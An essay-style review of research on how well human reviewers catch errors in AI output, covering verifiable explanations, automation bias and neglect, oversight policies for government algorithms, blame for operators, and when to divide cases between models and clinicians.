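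The results fit the theory well, but the mazes were an unusually favourable test because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A false sentence in a medical summary can look just like a true one. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether the findings extend to high stakes or to open-ended writing. Skitka's flight experiment is also hard to explain with the theory, because her students only had to glance at a reliable gauge and still followed most of the wrong directives. They were also tracking a moving target, so even a glance may have taken attention they needed for that task.

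Users of language models say they choose whether to check the output. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. One participant checked more when a mistake would matter more and when he could not rely on his own knowledge. Another checked only answers that seemed wrong or unclear, which would miss a clear and plausible fabrication.

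Quick checking becomes more important as models improve and errors become rarer. In the financial-statement example from *Counting the Bandages*, a 27-minute check to avoid a possible ten-hour loss was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. If better supporting information cut the check to three minutes, the threshold would fall to 0.5%.

### Explanations that a reader can check

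Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an answer only to the extent that it lets her verify that answer. Whether it faithfully describes how the system reached the answer matters much less. For example, a list of a model's numerical weights can be faithful but useless for checking a single decision, while a justification that the system invented afterwards can be useful if the reader can confirm each step.

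One of their examples concerns Albert Einstein's birthplace. If a system answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that says so, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence alone. Highlighting helps the reader much less when a system classifies a film review as positive. The system might highlight praise for the special effects in a review that ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words are a plausible reason for the answer, but the reader has to read the whole review to find out that the answer is wrong.

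Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments, looking for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the results, the AI's explanation did not let the person verify its answer, and the pair did not beat the better partner. In three more, the pair did beat the better partner, but did equally well when the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. In the remaining five, the explanation let the person verify the answer, and the pair did better than either alone.

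The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five results, and the tasks differed as much as the explanations did. The successes included mazes and trivia questions, whose answers a person can confirm, while many of the failures involved predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, which no explanation can let a judge verify in advance. Fok and Weld accept this, and think most real decisions can't be easily verified whatever the explanation. Their theory therefore supports open access for some tasks and counts against it for others. Summarising notes is one of the better candidates, because a reader can answer most questions about the summary by checking the notes.

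Even then, a failed check may not show that a claim is false. If a proposed route through a maze crosses a wall, another route may still lead to that exit. Similarly, if a link leads to an irrelevant passage, the sentence may still be true even though the link is wrong.

### One summary with two kinds of support

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) used GPT-4 to summarise real medical notes and link each claim to the passage behind it. One summary wrongly said the doctor had requested tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure. When the reader pointed at that claim, the screen highlighted the line in the notes, which said her blood pressure was stable and she should continue as before, with no mention of tests.

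Suppose the same summary came instead with a paragraph explaining that the patient has high blood pressure, that doctors usually monitor this condition, and that the summary therefore includes follow-up tests. Each step sounds sensible, but the reader would still have to search the notes to find the mistake, and she may be less inclined to do so. Fok and Weld cite several experiments in which merely having an explanation increased people's trust.

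Kambhamettu and colleagues compared reading with and without links, though they did not test a paragraph of reasoning. Twenty people, mostly from a hospital's patient and family council, answered questions about the notes. Where the summary contained an error, they answered correctly 70% of the time with links and 12.5% without. They were also faster with links, averaging 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. They felt no more confident with links, so the improvement didn't come from a general increase in trust.

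These are large effects from a small study, and its questions directed readers to the passages that were wrong. A patient at home would not have those questions as a guide. Doctors checked 159 of the links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. An expert typically took 10 to 25 minutes to check one short summary and its links. At that rate, checking the clinic's 300 daily summaries would take at least 50 hours, so the clinic would have to release the links unchecked or give up the saving.

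Omissions are still hard to catch, because an allergy missing from the summary has no sentence there to link to the notes. The software partly addresses this by letting readers highlight every passage in the notes that the summary covers. The allergy would then be unhighlighted, but so would most of the other material in the eleven pages of notes.

Even with a link to the evidence for a claim, readers must still judge whether it supports the claim. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that verification involves both finding the evidence and judging it. The order of the evidence can help too. In a user study by Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), reported in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, people who saw the most useful sentences first judged claims more accurately and read fewer sentences than people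 who saw a fixed selection. But *VArify* (2026) warns that giving users more to inspect may simply move the work onto them.

### Three kinds of supporting information

| What the information is about | Examples | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Known limits, warnings, training | A notice that the model often muddles the order of events |
| This output | Confidence scores, reasoning, sources | A mark beside the two least certain sentences |
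| The task | Original documents, background facts | The notes, and the normal range for a kidney test |

A reader can use information about the system to decide where to look for mistakes, as Lee and See's idea of specific trust requires, but not to determine whether today's summary is wrong. Information about the output can point to a particular sentence, but it often comes from the model that made the mistake. The original notes don't depend on the model, so she can use them to catch its mistakes. A citation combines the last two kinds of information, and is of little use if the reader can't open the document it names.

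Background facts matter most to readers without training. Stein argues in *When the Machine Is Usually Right* that many users don't know what a good answer looks like, so they judge by fluency and may never notice errors. This is probably the most serious objection to open access. Background facts can supply some of the missing knowledge. If the normal range is printed beside her kidney result, the patient can see that calling it "normal" is wrong. She still couldn't judge whether the proposed treatment suits someone with her other illnesses, because the background she would need for that amounts to a medical education.

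### Less experienced workers gain the most

The best-known evidence that wider access helps comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions about business software. Their employer introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. It suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore, and linked to the company's technical documents.

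Because agents got the tool at different times, the researchers could compare changes in each agent's work with changes among colleagues who didn't yet have it. On average, the tool raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15%. The increase was 36% for the least skilled fifth. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents who had the tool and two months' experience did as well as agents who had more than six months' experience but no tool.

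A deployer who gave such a tool only to their best staff would therefore have missed most of the benefit. But the gain doesn't show that novices could tell good suggestions from bad ones. Suppose suggestions are right 80% of the time, a novice working alone is right 60% of the time, and an expert 90%. If both accept every suggestion without judging it, the novice improves by 20 points and the expert gets worse by ten, which is roughly the pattern in the real results.

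Agents followed 38% of the tool's suggestions on average, but the study didn't measure whether the ones they rejected were the bad ones. The top agents followed more suggestions over time even though the quality of their work had slipped, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some may have relied on the tool too much. But agents who had used the tool for a few months handled chats faster than before even when it was out of service, and the improvement was concentrated among those who had followed its suggestions closely. They had apparently learned from it, though these estimates are noisy and measure speed, not accuracy.

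Service can become faster or better even when the answers don't improve. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found that AI could improve interactions with customers without resolving more of their problems.

The support agents also had advantages that the public lacks. They had three hours of training on the tool and a manager who reviewed some of their chats, and a customer could tell them during the chat if a suggested fix had failed. Customers saw a suggestion only if an agent chose to send it. The study is good evidence for giving output to less experienced staff, but it did not test giving it directly to customers.

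## The case for holding the institution responsible

Qualified review and open access both rely on a reader to notice the errors in each output. Supporters of institutional responsibility think this asks too much of one person. The clinic chose the summariser, decides how many summaries a locum reads in an hour and controls whether she can open the notes. On this view, the clinic should have to show that the summaries are good enough for their purpose before anyone relies on them. If it wants to count the locum's review as a safeguard, it should also have to show that locums working in those conditions catch errors.

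Most of the burden of checking output now falls on readers. AI companies tell users to double-check it but give them almost no means of doing so, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer is formally in the loop but cannot in practice judge independently, perhaps because she lacks time, evidence or authority. It proposes testing what reviewers can do instead of taking their presence as proof of control.

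### What 41 oversight policies assume

The most detailed version of this argument concerns governments, which use algorithms to score defendants, benefit claimants and families suspected of child neglect. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents on how people should oversee such tools, including laws, bills, official guidance, court rulings and the manuals for two controversial kinds of risk score. He found three approaches and objected to each.

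| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by machine | 20 | A token human is enough to escape the restriction |
| Leave the final decision to human discretion | 14 | People tend to override the algorithm in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Nobody defines it, and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

Many of the laws in the first group, which includes the EU's data protection regulation, also let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision. But people have to know about this right, and the decision may already have harmed them by the time they use it.

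On discretion, Green cites police in London who judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake, often overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so detained more people. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical might have helped the police, but would probably have made the judges' decisions worse.

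Policymakers who want "meaningful" review usually mean that reviewers can disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Judges can already disagree. In some studies, explanations meant to help people understand the algorithm led them to trust wrong recommendations more. Reviewers may also fail to weigh all the information, since automation bias persisted in experiments even after training. Risk scores also made people unknowingly give more weight to risk than to other considerations.

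Green concludes that people can't reliably perform any of these functions, which is somewhat stronger than his evidence supports. He notes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. He also cites experiments in which people did better if they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion, and he calls the upper limit of human oversight an open question. This mixed record is a better reason to test each arrangement than to assume that all of them fail.

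### How review can make a bad tool acceptable

Green's other main objection is that ineffective review does harm by reassuring people about tools they would otherwise reject. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of warnings with each score and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence can't improve sentencing and so gives judges no reason to use it.

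Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, though he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Suppose 96 of every 100 suggested matches are false, and officers reject 90% of the false ones and none of the true ones. Even these excellent reviewers would accept about ten false matches along with the four true ones, so no realistic reviewer could make the system safe to base arrests on.

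Very little human review seems to be enough to reassure the public. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in which 7,651 participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer removed this difference, even when the reviewer gave the recommendation minimal scrutiny.

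The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a seminar summary, describes the design of one online experiment. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a robot, human or hybrid court, and varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief.

These experiments measured how fair a procedure seemed, not whether its decisions were right. People may reasonably care that a human has the last word, even if she seldom uses it. But if a brief review wins as much approval as a thorough one, public opinion gives courts no reason to review thoroughly. Chen and colleagues warn that nominal oversight could make a seriously flawed process look legitimate, which they call "human-washing".

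### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much cooling water, when there was too little. No instrument showed them the level in the steam generators, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. The plant's managers had also known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging, and had kept the reactor running. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but they made them using the information the control room's designers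 had given them.

Blaming the operator can also leave the fault in place. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe the collision of the American destroyer *John S. McCain*, whose helmsmen lost track of which station was steering the ship. Their screens showed which station had control only in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system across its destroyers.

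A doctor who reviews treatment recommendations under Anthropic's November 2026 policy could be blamed for errors she had little means of catching, because she is responsible for what she approves even if nobody has shown her the patient's records. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) proposes that the law assign responsibility based on how the deployer set up the review, because many failures are outside the reviewer's control. *Humans Outside the Loop* would shift liability to the people outside the loop, and notes that makers of AI products often limit their liability by contract.

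### What the institution would have to prove

Green's alternative would require an agency to complete two stages before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. In the first, the agency writes a report justifying the tool. Green would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the tool became. For other uses, the agency considers how much individual judgment the decision needs and how reliable the algorithm is, based on rigorous and transparent tests. A reliable algorithm could make most decisions that need little judgment. If the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of judgment, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless studies show that the algorithm helps them.

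If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it also has to test them together. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, then repeating them with the professionals who would use the tool. The agency should adopt the tool only if these experiments suggest that it improves decisions and that staff can oversee it as expected. It would then have to keep monitoring the staff, for example by checking whether they override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

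In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the tool. Green models this on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval, after a public meeting, before they use surveillance technology.

Most of the policies Green surveyed let an agency assume that human review works until somebody shows otherwise. He would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which couldn't count review as a safeguard without evidence that it works. He doesn't want to remove reviewers and let algorithms run by themselves.

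### From risk scores to generated text

Green says that much of his analysis also applies outside government, but he wrote about tools that mostly produce scores, predictions and matches. His points about misplaced blame and reviews that are only a formality apply to language models with little change, since they concern how organisations use reviewers. His evidence that people review badly is harder to apply, because a locum with the patient's notes can look up a penicillin allergy, while a judge has no way to look up whether a defendant will reoffend. We therefore need separate measurements of how often people catch errors in generated text.

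Green also argues that algorithms are unsuited to decisions requiring individual judgment because they follow predetermined rules. This is less true of language models. A model can read a tenant's letter explaining why she fell behind on rent, which a score with fixed inputs would leave out. Rigidity is therefore no longer the main problem, but the model may still weigh the letter badly, and the tenant may object to a machine weighing it at all.

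Proving that a tool is fit for use is harder when its output is text. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) examines this problem in policing. Developers of a facial recognition system have to define a correct match and measure how often the system finds it, so they produce some evidence about its accuracy as they build it. A police force can give a language model a new task by writing a prompt, without measuring anything. There may also be no agreed standard to measure against, because an intelligence summary can mislead by what it leaves out even if every sentence in it is true. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until there is adequate evidence.

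A deployer with one fixed task can still test how well the model does it. The clinic can list the errors that matter most, such as a missing allergy or a wrong dose, and count them in a sample. It couldn't afford to have experts check 300 summaries every day, but it might afford it once. If the experts found no serious errors in a random sample of 300, the clinic could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its summaries contained one. It would have to repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model, and the result wouldn't apply to the referral letters that staff had started writing with the same tool.

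Green's second stage is the hardest to apply to private deployers. A clinic has no city council to approve its report, and a clinic that reviews its own report has an interest in approving it. A regulator or an insurer could take the council's place, though neither is accountable to patients as a council is to voters.

### What else a reviewer might be for

Catching errors is only one reason to have a reviewer. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that policymakers might want a human in the loop to play:

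| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counter bias |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as more than a set of data |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks |
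| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job for a human |
| Interface | Connect the system with the people who use it |

Policymakers rarely specify which of these they want, so it is impossible to tell whether adding a person has worked. Crootof and colleagues also warn against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Regulators fall into it when they add a human to make up for a machine's weaknesses and forget that the combination has its own weaknesses.

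A low catch rate counts against a reviewer whose job is to correct errors, but it may matter little in some of the other roles. A doctor who explains a refusal of treatment to a patient and listens to the patient's objections may be worth having even if she never corrects the summary. A clinic that wants a doctor for this purpose shouldn't also rely on her to notice allergies missing from the summary.

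Defenders of review can also argue that a fallible check is often better than none. Michigan once used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case, according to Crootof and colleagues. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole difference. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud.

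At an error rate of 93%, almost any reviewer will remove more errors than she adds. But Green would reply that Michigan should never have used a system that bad, and that testing it first would have revealed the problem. As systems improve, it becomes less safe to assume that review helps. The clinic's reviewer improved summaries when 10% were wrong but made them worse when 2% were. So the defence is most convincing for tools that a careful institution would have rejected.

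The objection to requiring proof before use has more force when a deployer has a useful tool but no evidence yet about its reviewers. Experiments take time, and a small clinic may not be able to run them. If it can't use the summariser until it has proof, its patients lose the tool's benefits in the meantime. The clinic could reasonably keep a reviewer while it collects the evidence, provided it doesn't treat her presence as a reason to accept a riskier tool.

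There is also a case for naming a responsible person. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) presents human oversight as a way to close "responsibility gaps", where nobody is clearly responsible for what a system does, as long as designers give the overseer real control. Making the institution responsible could reopen such a gap, because a manager can blame the supplier and the supplier can point to a clause in the contract.

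The operator and the institution can both be responsible. Crootof and colleagues think a human in the loop may fairly be held responsible if she has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Green wouldn't excuse operators completely either, but would judge them by whether the institution gave them a task they could reasonably perform. A locum who had the notes open and signed without looking would be accountable for the missing allergy, but if she had no access to the notes, the clinic would have to explain why it asked her to sign.

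## The case for removing the reviewer or dividing the cases

Almost any reviewer would have improved Michigan's fraud system, because it was nearly always wrong. But if a model makes fewer mistakes than its reviewers, it is right more often than they are when they disagree, so reviewers who insist on their own answers add errors. Some people conclude that such a model should work alone. Others would divide the cases, giving each one to the model or to a person but seldom to both.

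The clinic's reviewer corrects 40% of wrong summaries and spoils 2% of right ones, so she helps only if more than about 4.8% of summaries start out wrong. The same threshold applies to any group of cases. Suppose the model gets 1% of summaries wrong for 800 patients with short histories and 10% wrong for 200 patients with long ones. With no review, 28 of the 1,000 summaries are wrong. If the reviewer checks them all, about 36 end up wrong. If she checks only the summaries of long histories, about 24 do.

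### Physicians overriding a better model

Real reviewers can fall on the wrong side of this threshold. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer with its sources from an assistant built on Llama 4 Scout, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

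That is a good result for the physicians. But the study's counts also show how the assistant would have done without them:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| Assistant wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |

The assistant alone was right 87.5% of the time. The physicians did better with the assistant than without it, but worse than the assistant alone. If we treat the physicians as its reviewers, they caught 34% of its errors (31 of 92) and wrongly overrode 10% of its correct answers (67 of 644). At those rates, review lowers the error rate only if the model is wrong more than about 24% of the time. This one was wrong 12.5% of the time, and review raised the error rate to 17.4%.

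In 61 of the 67 false overrides, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not switch to the right one. A reviewer who reads the model's answer before forming her own might override fewer right answers, though she would probably catch fewer wrong ones too.

### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

The argument for dividing cases draws mainly on an experiment with 227 professional radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The AI was CheXpert, which is an image classifier rather than a language model. It was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gives the probability that a patient has each of several abnormalities. It uses only the image, whereas radiologists usually also have the patient's history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. The history can change the likely diagnosis.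 For example, a cloudy patch on a lung is probably pus if the patient has had a persistent cough, but without a cough it is more likely to be blood, which may mean cancer.

Every radiologist saw the X-rays. The researchers varied separately whether the radiologists also saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's history, which made four conditions. Most of the radiologists (159) read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 in each condition. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without the predictions and then again with them.

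For each abnormality, the radiologists estimated a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured the accuracy of these answers as agreement with the averaged judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the patient's history brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the experts' verdict. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, did not improve them.

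In this average, gains and losses cancelled out. The predictions helped when they were confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. Radiologists who had been unsure did better with the predictions, but those who had been confident that nothing was wrong did worse.

### Two mistakes in weighing the AI's prediction

Extra information can't, on average, hurt someone who weighs it correctly, because she can ignore whatever is useless. To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted their estimates to a formula for updating a belief:

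log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Odds are another way of writing a probability, so a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. For someone who weighs everything correctly, *b* and *d* both equal 1. In the version that fitted best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

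The other mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, when it was based on the same X-ray the radiologist had read. Suppose one patient in five has an abnormality. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 70%, while the AI's estimate is 40%. Because 40% is above the 20% average, she counts it as further evidence of the abnormality. Giving it full weight would raise her estimate to 86%, and a weight of 0.26 would raise it to about 75%. But the AI's 40% already reflects the shadow. If the AI usually gives a higher figure when such a shadow is a real abnormality, she should lower her estimate.

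The radiologists made this kind of error. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, though weighing the prediction correctly would have lowered them.

A radiologist who only underweights the AI's prediction still adjusts in the right direction, so the prediction helps her less than it should but never makes her decision worse. If she ignores the overlap between the AI's information and her own, she can adjust too far or in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues inferred both mistakes from which formula fitted best, an analysis they had not registered in advance. Their finding that uncertain predictions did harm doesn't depend on the formula, because it comes directly from the experiment.

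### Why these mistakes favour dividing the cases

If radiologists weighed evidence correctly, there would be no reason to hide the AI's predictions from them. A hospital could save time by letting the AI decide the clearest cases, and give radiologists its predictions for all the others.

With the radiologists as they were, showing them the AI's predictions was seldom the best choice. When the AI predicted with high confidence that nothing was wrong, it did better alone than a radiologist who saw its prediction. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. Seeing the predictions also slowed the radiologists by about 4%.

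Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best division of cases for one abnormality, cloudiness in the lung, assuming each radiologist reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is extremely costly, people should decide about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every case unaided, that division reduced the harm from wrong decisions and saved about $4.90 a patient.

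Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has proposed a slightly different arrangement, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's predictions only when they were unsure.

Both proposals assume that radiologists will keep making the same mistakes. The participants had studied 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand, so brief training evidently wasn't enough, but longer experience or regular feedback might be. About 48% of the participants improved with the AI's help. If the rest could learn to, the best division would give many more cases to radiologists working with the AI.

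Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusion applies to generative AI. A radiologist can't check a bare figure of 40%, whereas a locum can check a sentence of a summary against the notes. But the problem of overlapping evidence could easily carry over. If the notes wrongly say that a patient has no allergies and the summary repeats the error, the locum may mistake one piece of evidence for two.

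### Trials with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the corresponding result for language models. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis, including the evidence for and against each possibility and the proposed next steps.

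Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial was small, and its results are compatible with the model lowering physicians' scores by as much as 4 points or raising them by as much as 8. GPT-4 alone had an advantage because the researchers had refined its prompt, while the physicians wrote their own. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little, so poor prompting and dismissal of good suggestions are only hypotheses.

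Later trials have mostly reversed the finding that the model doesn't help physicians. In a follow-up with 92 physicians choosing how to manage a patient's care, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 compare its assessment with the clinician's and comment on the differences. The 70 clinicians in that trial scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether they or GPT-4 assessed the case first, compared with 75% without GPT-4.

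The finding that the model does better alone has held up more often:

| Participants | Model | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 American physicians | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| 70 American clinicians | GPT-4, customised | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| 58 physicians in Pakistan | GPT-4o | 43% | 71% | Higher than 71% |
| 68 medical students | GPT-4o | 32.4% | 77.5% | Lower than 77.5% |
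| 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The trials used different cases and scoring, so results can't be compared across rows. In the second row, the difference between the aided clinicians and the model alone was not statistically significant. The Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes, according to LUMS, the university whose researchers ran the trial.

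*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports an exception, in which students using a model outperformed both their unaided classmates and the model alone. Each student solved only three cases, but the result shows that a person with a model does not always do worse than the model alone.

The GPT-5 trial is the most informative about why physicians fall short. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), the aided group listed up to three diagnoses before seeing GPT-5's suggestion. Physicians corrected their lists in only 85 of the 178 cases where the list was wrong and the suggestion was right. Of the 69 lists that were right at first, only one became wrong because of a wrong suggestion. Like the radiologists, these physicians lost far more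 accuracy by giving the model too little weight than by following its wrong suggestions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider research in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria. People working with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone, but the evidence was highly uncertain.

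### Somebody has to gather the facts

Goh and colleagues warned against using their results to justify diagnosis without a physician. Clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in each written case, whereas a doctor in a consultation has to draw them out of the patient. Bentegeac and colleagues make the same objection to their own trial. They also cite *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), which found that models outperformed people in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic.

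Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested a more realistic task in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, who revealed only what the doctors asked about. In some of these, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened to the conversation and showed the doctor suggestions. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it.

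The assistant alone was not significantly better than the doctors, whether or not they used it, and it got all its information from their questions. The study therefore gives little support for removing the doctors, but some for dividing the cases. On the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant, which suggests that it should not give advice when people already do well. That comparison was exploratory and needs repeating.

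The objection is weaker when the facts are already on paper. The clinic's summariser works from the same eleven pages that the locum would use, so she has no advantage unless she has met the patient. The objection is stronger for diagnosis. In the Pakistani trial, physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases, and LUMS reports that these involved warning signs and contextual factors. Those cases could go to physicians, but only if the hospital could recognise them beforehand.

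### Rare errors and unreviewed cases

A model that is right more often than a physician could still make worse mistakes. In the dermatology study, the physicians corrected 31 of the assistant's errors but got 67 questions wrong that it had answered correctly. Review would still have been worthwhile if the errors they corrected were, on average, more than 2.2 times as harmful as the ones they added. Accuracy scores can't show whether they were, because they count every wrong answer equally.

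A small trial may not contain any of the worst errors. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) estimate in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that a hospital would have to examine about 1,000 cases to expect ten examples of a serious harm that occurs in 1% of them. Supporters of automation can fairly reply that people also make rare and terrible mistakes, which is a reason to measure the severity of both human and model errors. Most of these trials did not measure the severity of either.

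Removing the reviewer also leaves no professional responsible for the individual case. Green proposes that the institution take responsibility instead. Amoei and colleagues would give named people the power to pause the tool and require them to order a new audit after any major change to the model. A patient harmed by an unreviewed decision would then have someone to hold responsible, though not anyone who had looked at her case.

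Existing rules limit a deployer's freedom to remove the reviewer or divide the cases. Anthropic requires qualified review however accurate the model is. It waives this requirement for decisions entirely in the affected person's favour, which already divides cases, but by who would suffer from a mistake, not by whether the model or the human reviewer is more accurate.

### Finding the cases the model gets wrong

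Dividing the cases requires a way to tell them apart. CheXpert attaches a probability to every prediction, so a hospital can sort X-rays by the model's confidence. The clinic's summaries have no such number.

A hypothetical example from Amoei and colleagues shows how much depends on this signal. Out of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. Giving every case to clinicians would produce 95 errors, and giving every case to the model would produce 75. A perfect signal would cut the total to 15. Dividing the cases at random would produce between 75 and 95, so without a useful signal the hospital would do better to give every case to the model.

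Disagreement between the clinician and the model is one possible signal. Amoei and colleagues propose that clinicians record their own judgment before seeing the model's, then send disagreements to a second clinician. In the example, this would flag at least the 140 cases in which only the first clinician or only the model was wrong. But a clinician would have to work through every case, which would lose the time that dividing the cases was meant to save.

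The signal also disappears if the model copies the clinician. Amoei and colleagues report that when GPT-4 answered second in the trial by Everett and colleagues, its answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. The prompt had told it to analyse the case independently. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should keep the clinician's answer out of the prompt.

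### What better models change

Better models strengthen the argument from arithmetic. When Chanda and colleagues ran their assistant on GPT-5 instead, it answered 93% of a set of dermatology questions correctly. If physicians had reviewed those answers, catching errors and wrongly overriding correct answers at the same rates as before, they would have doubled the error rate from 7% to about 14%. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-5. Physicians may learn to override them less often, which would reduce the harm from review but leave less reason to pay for it.

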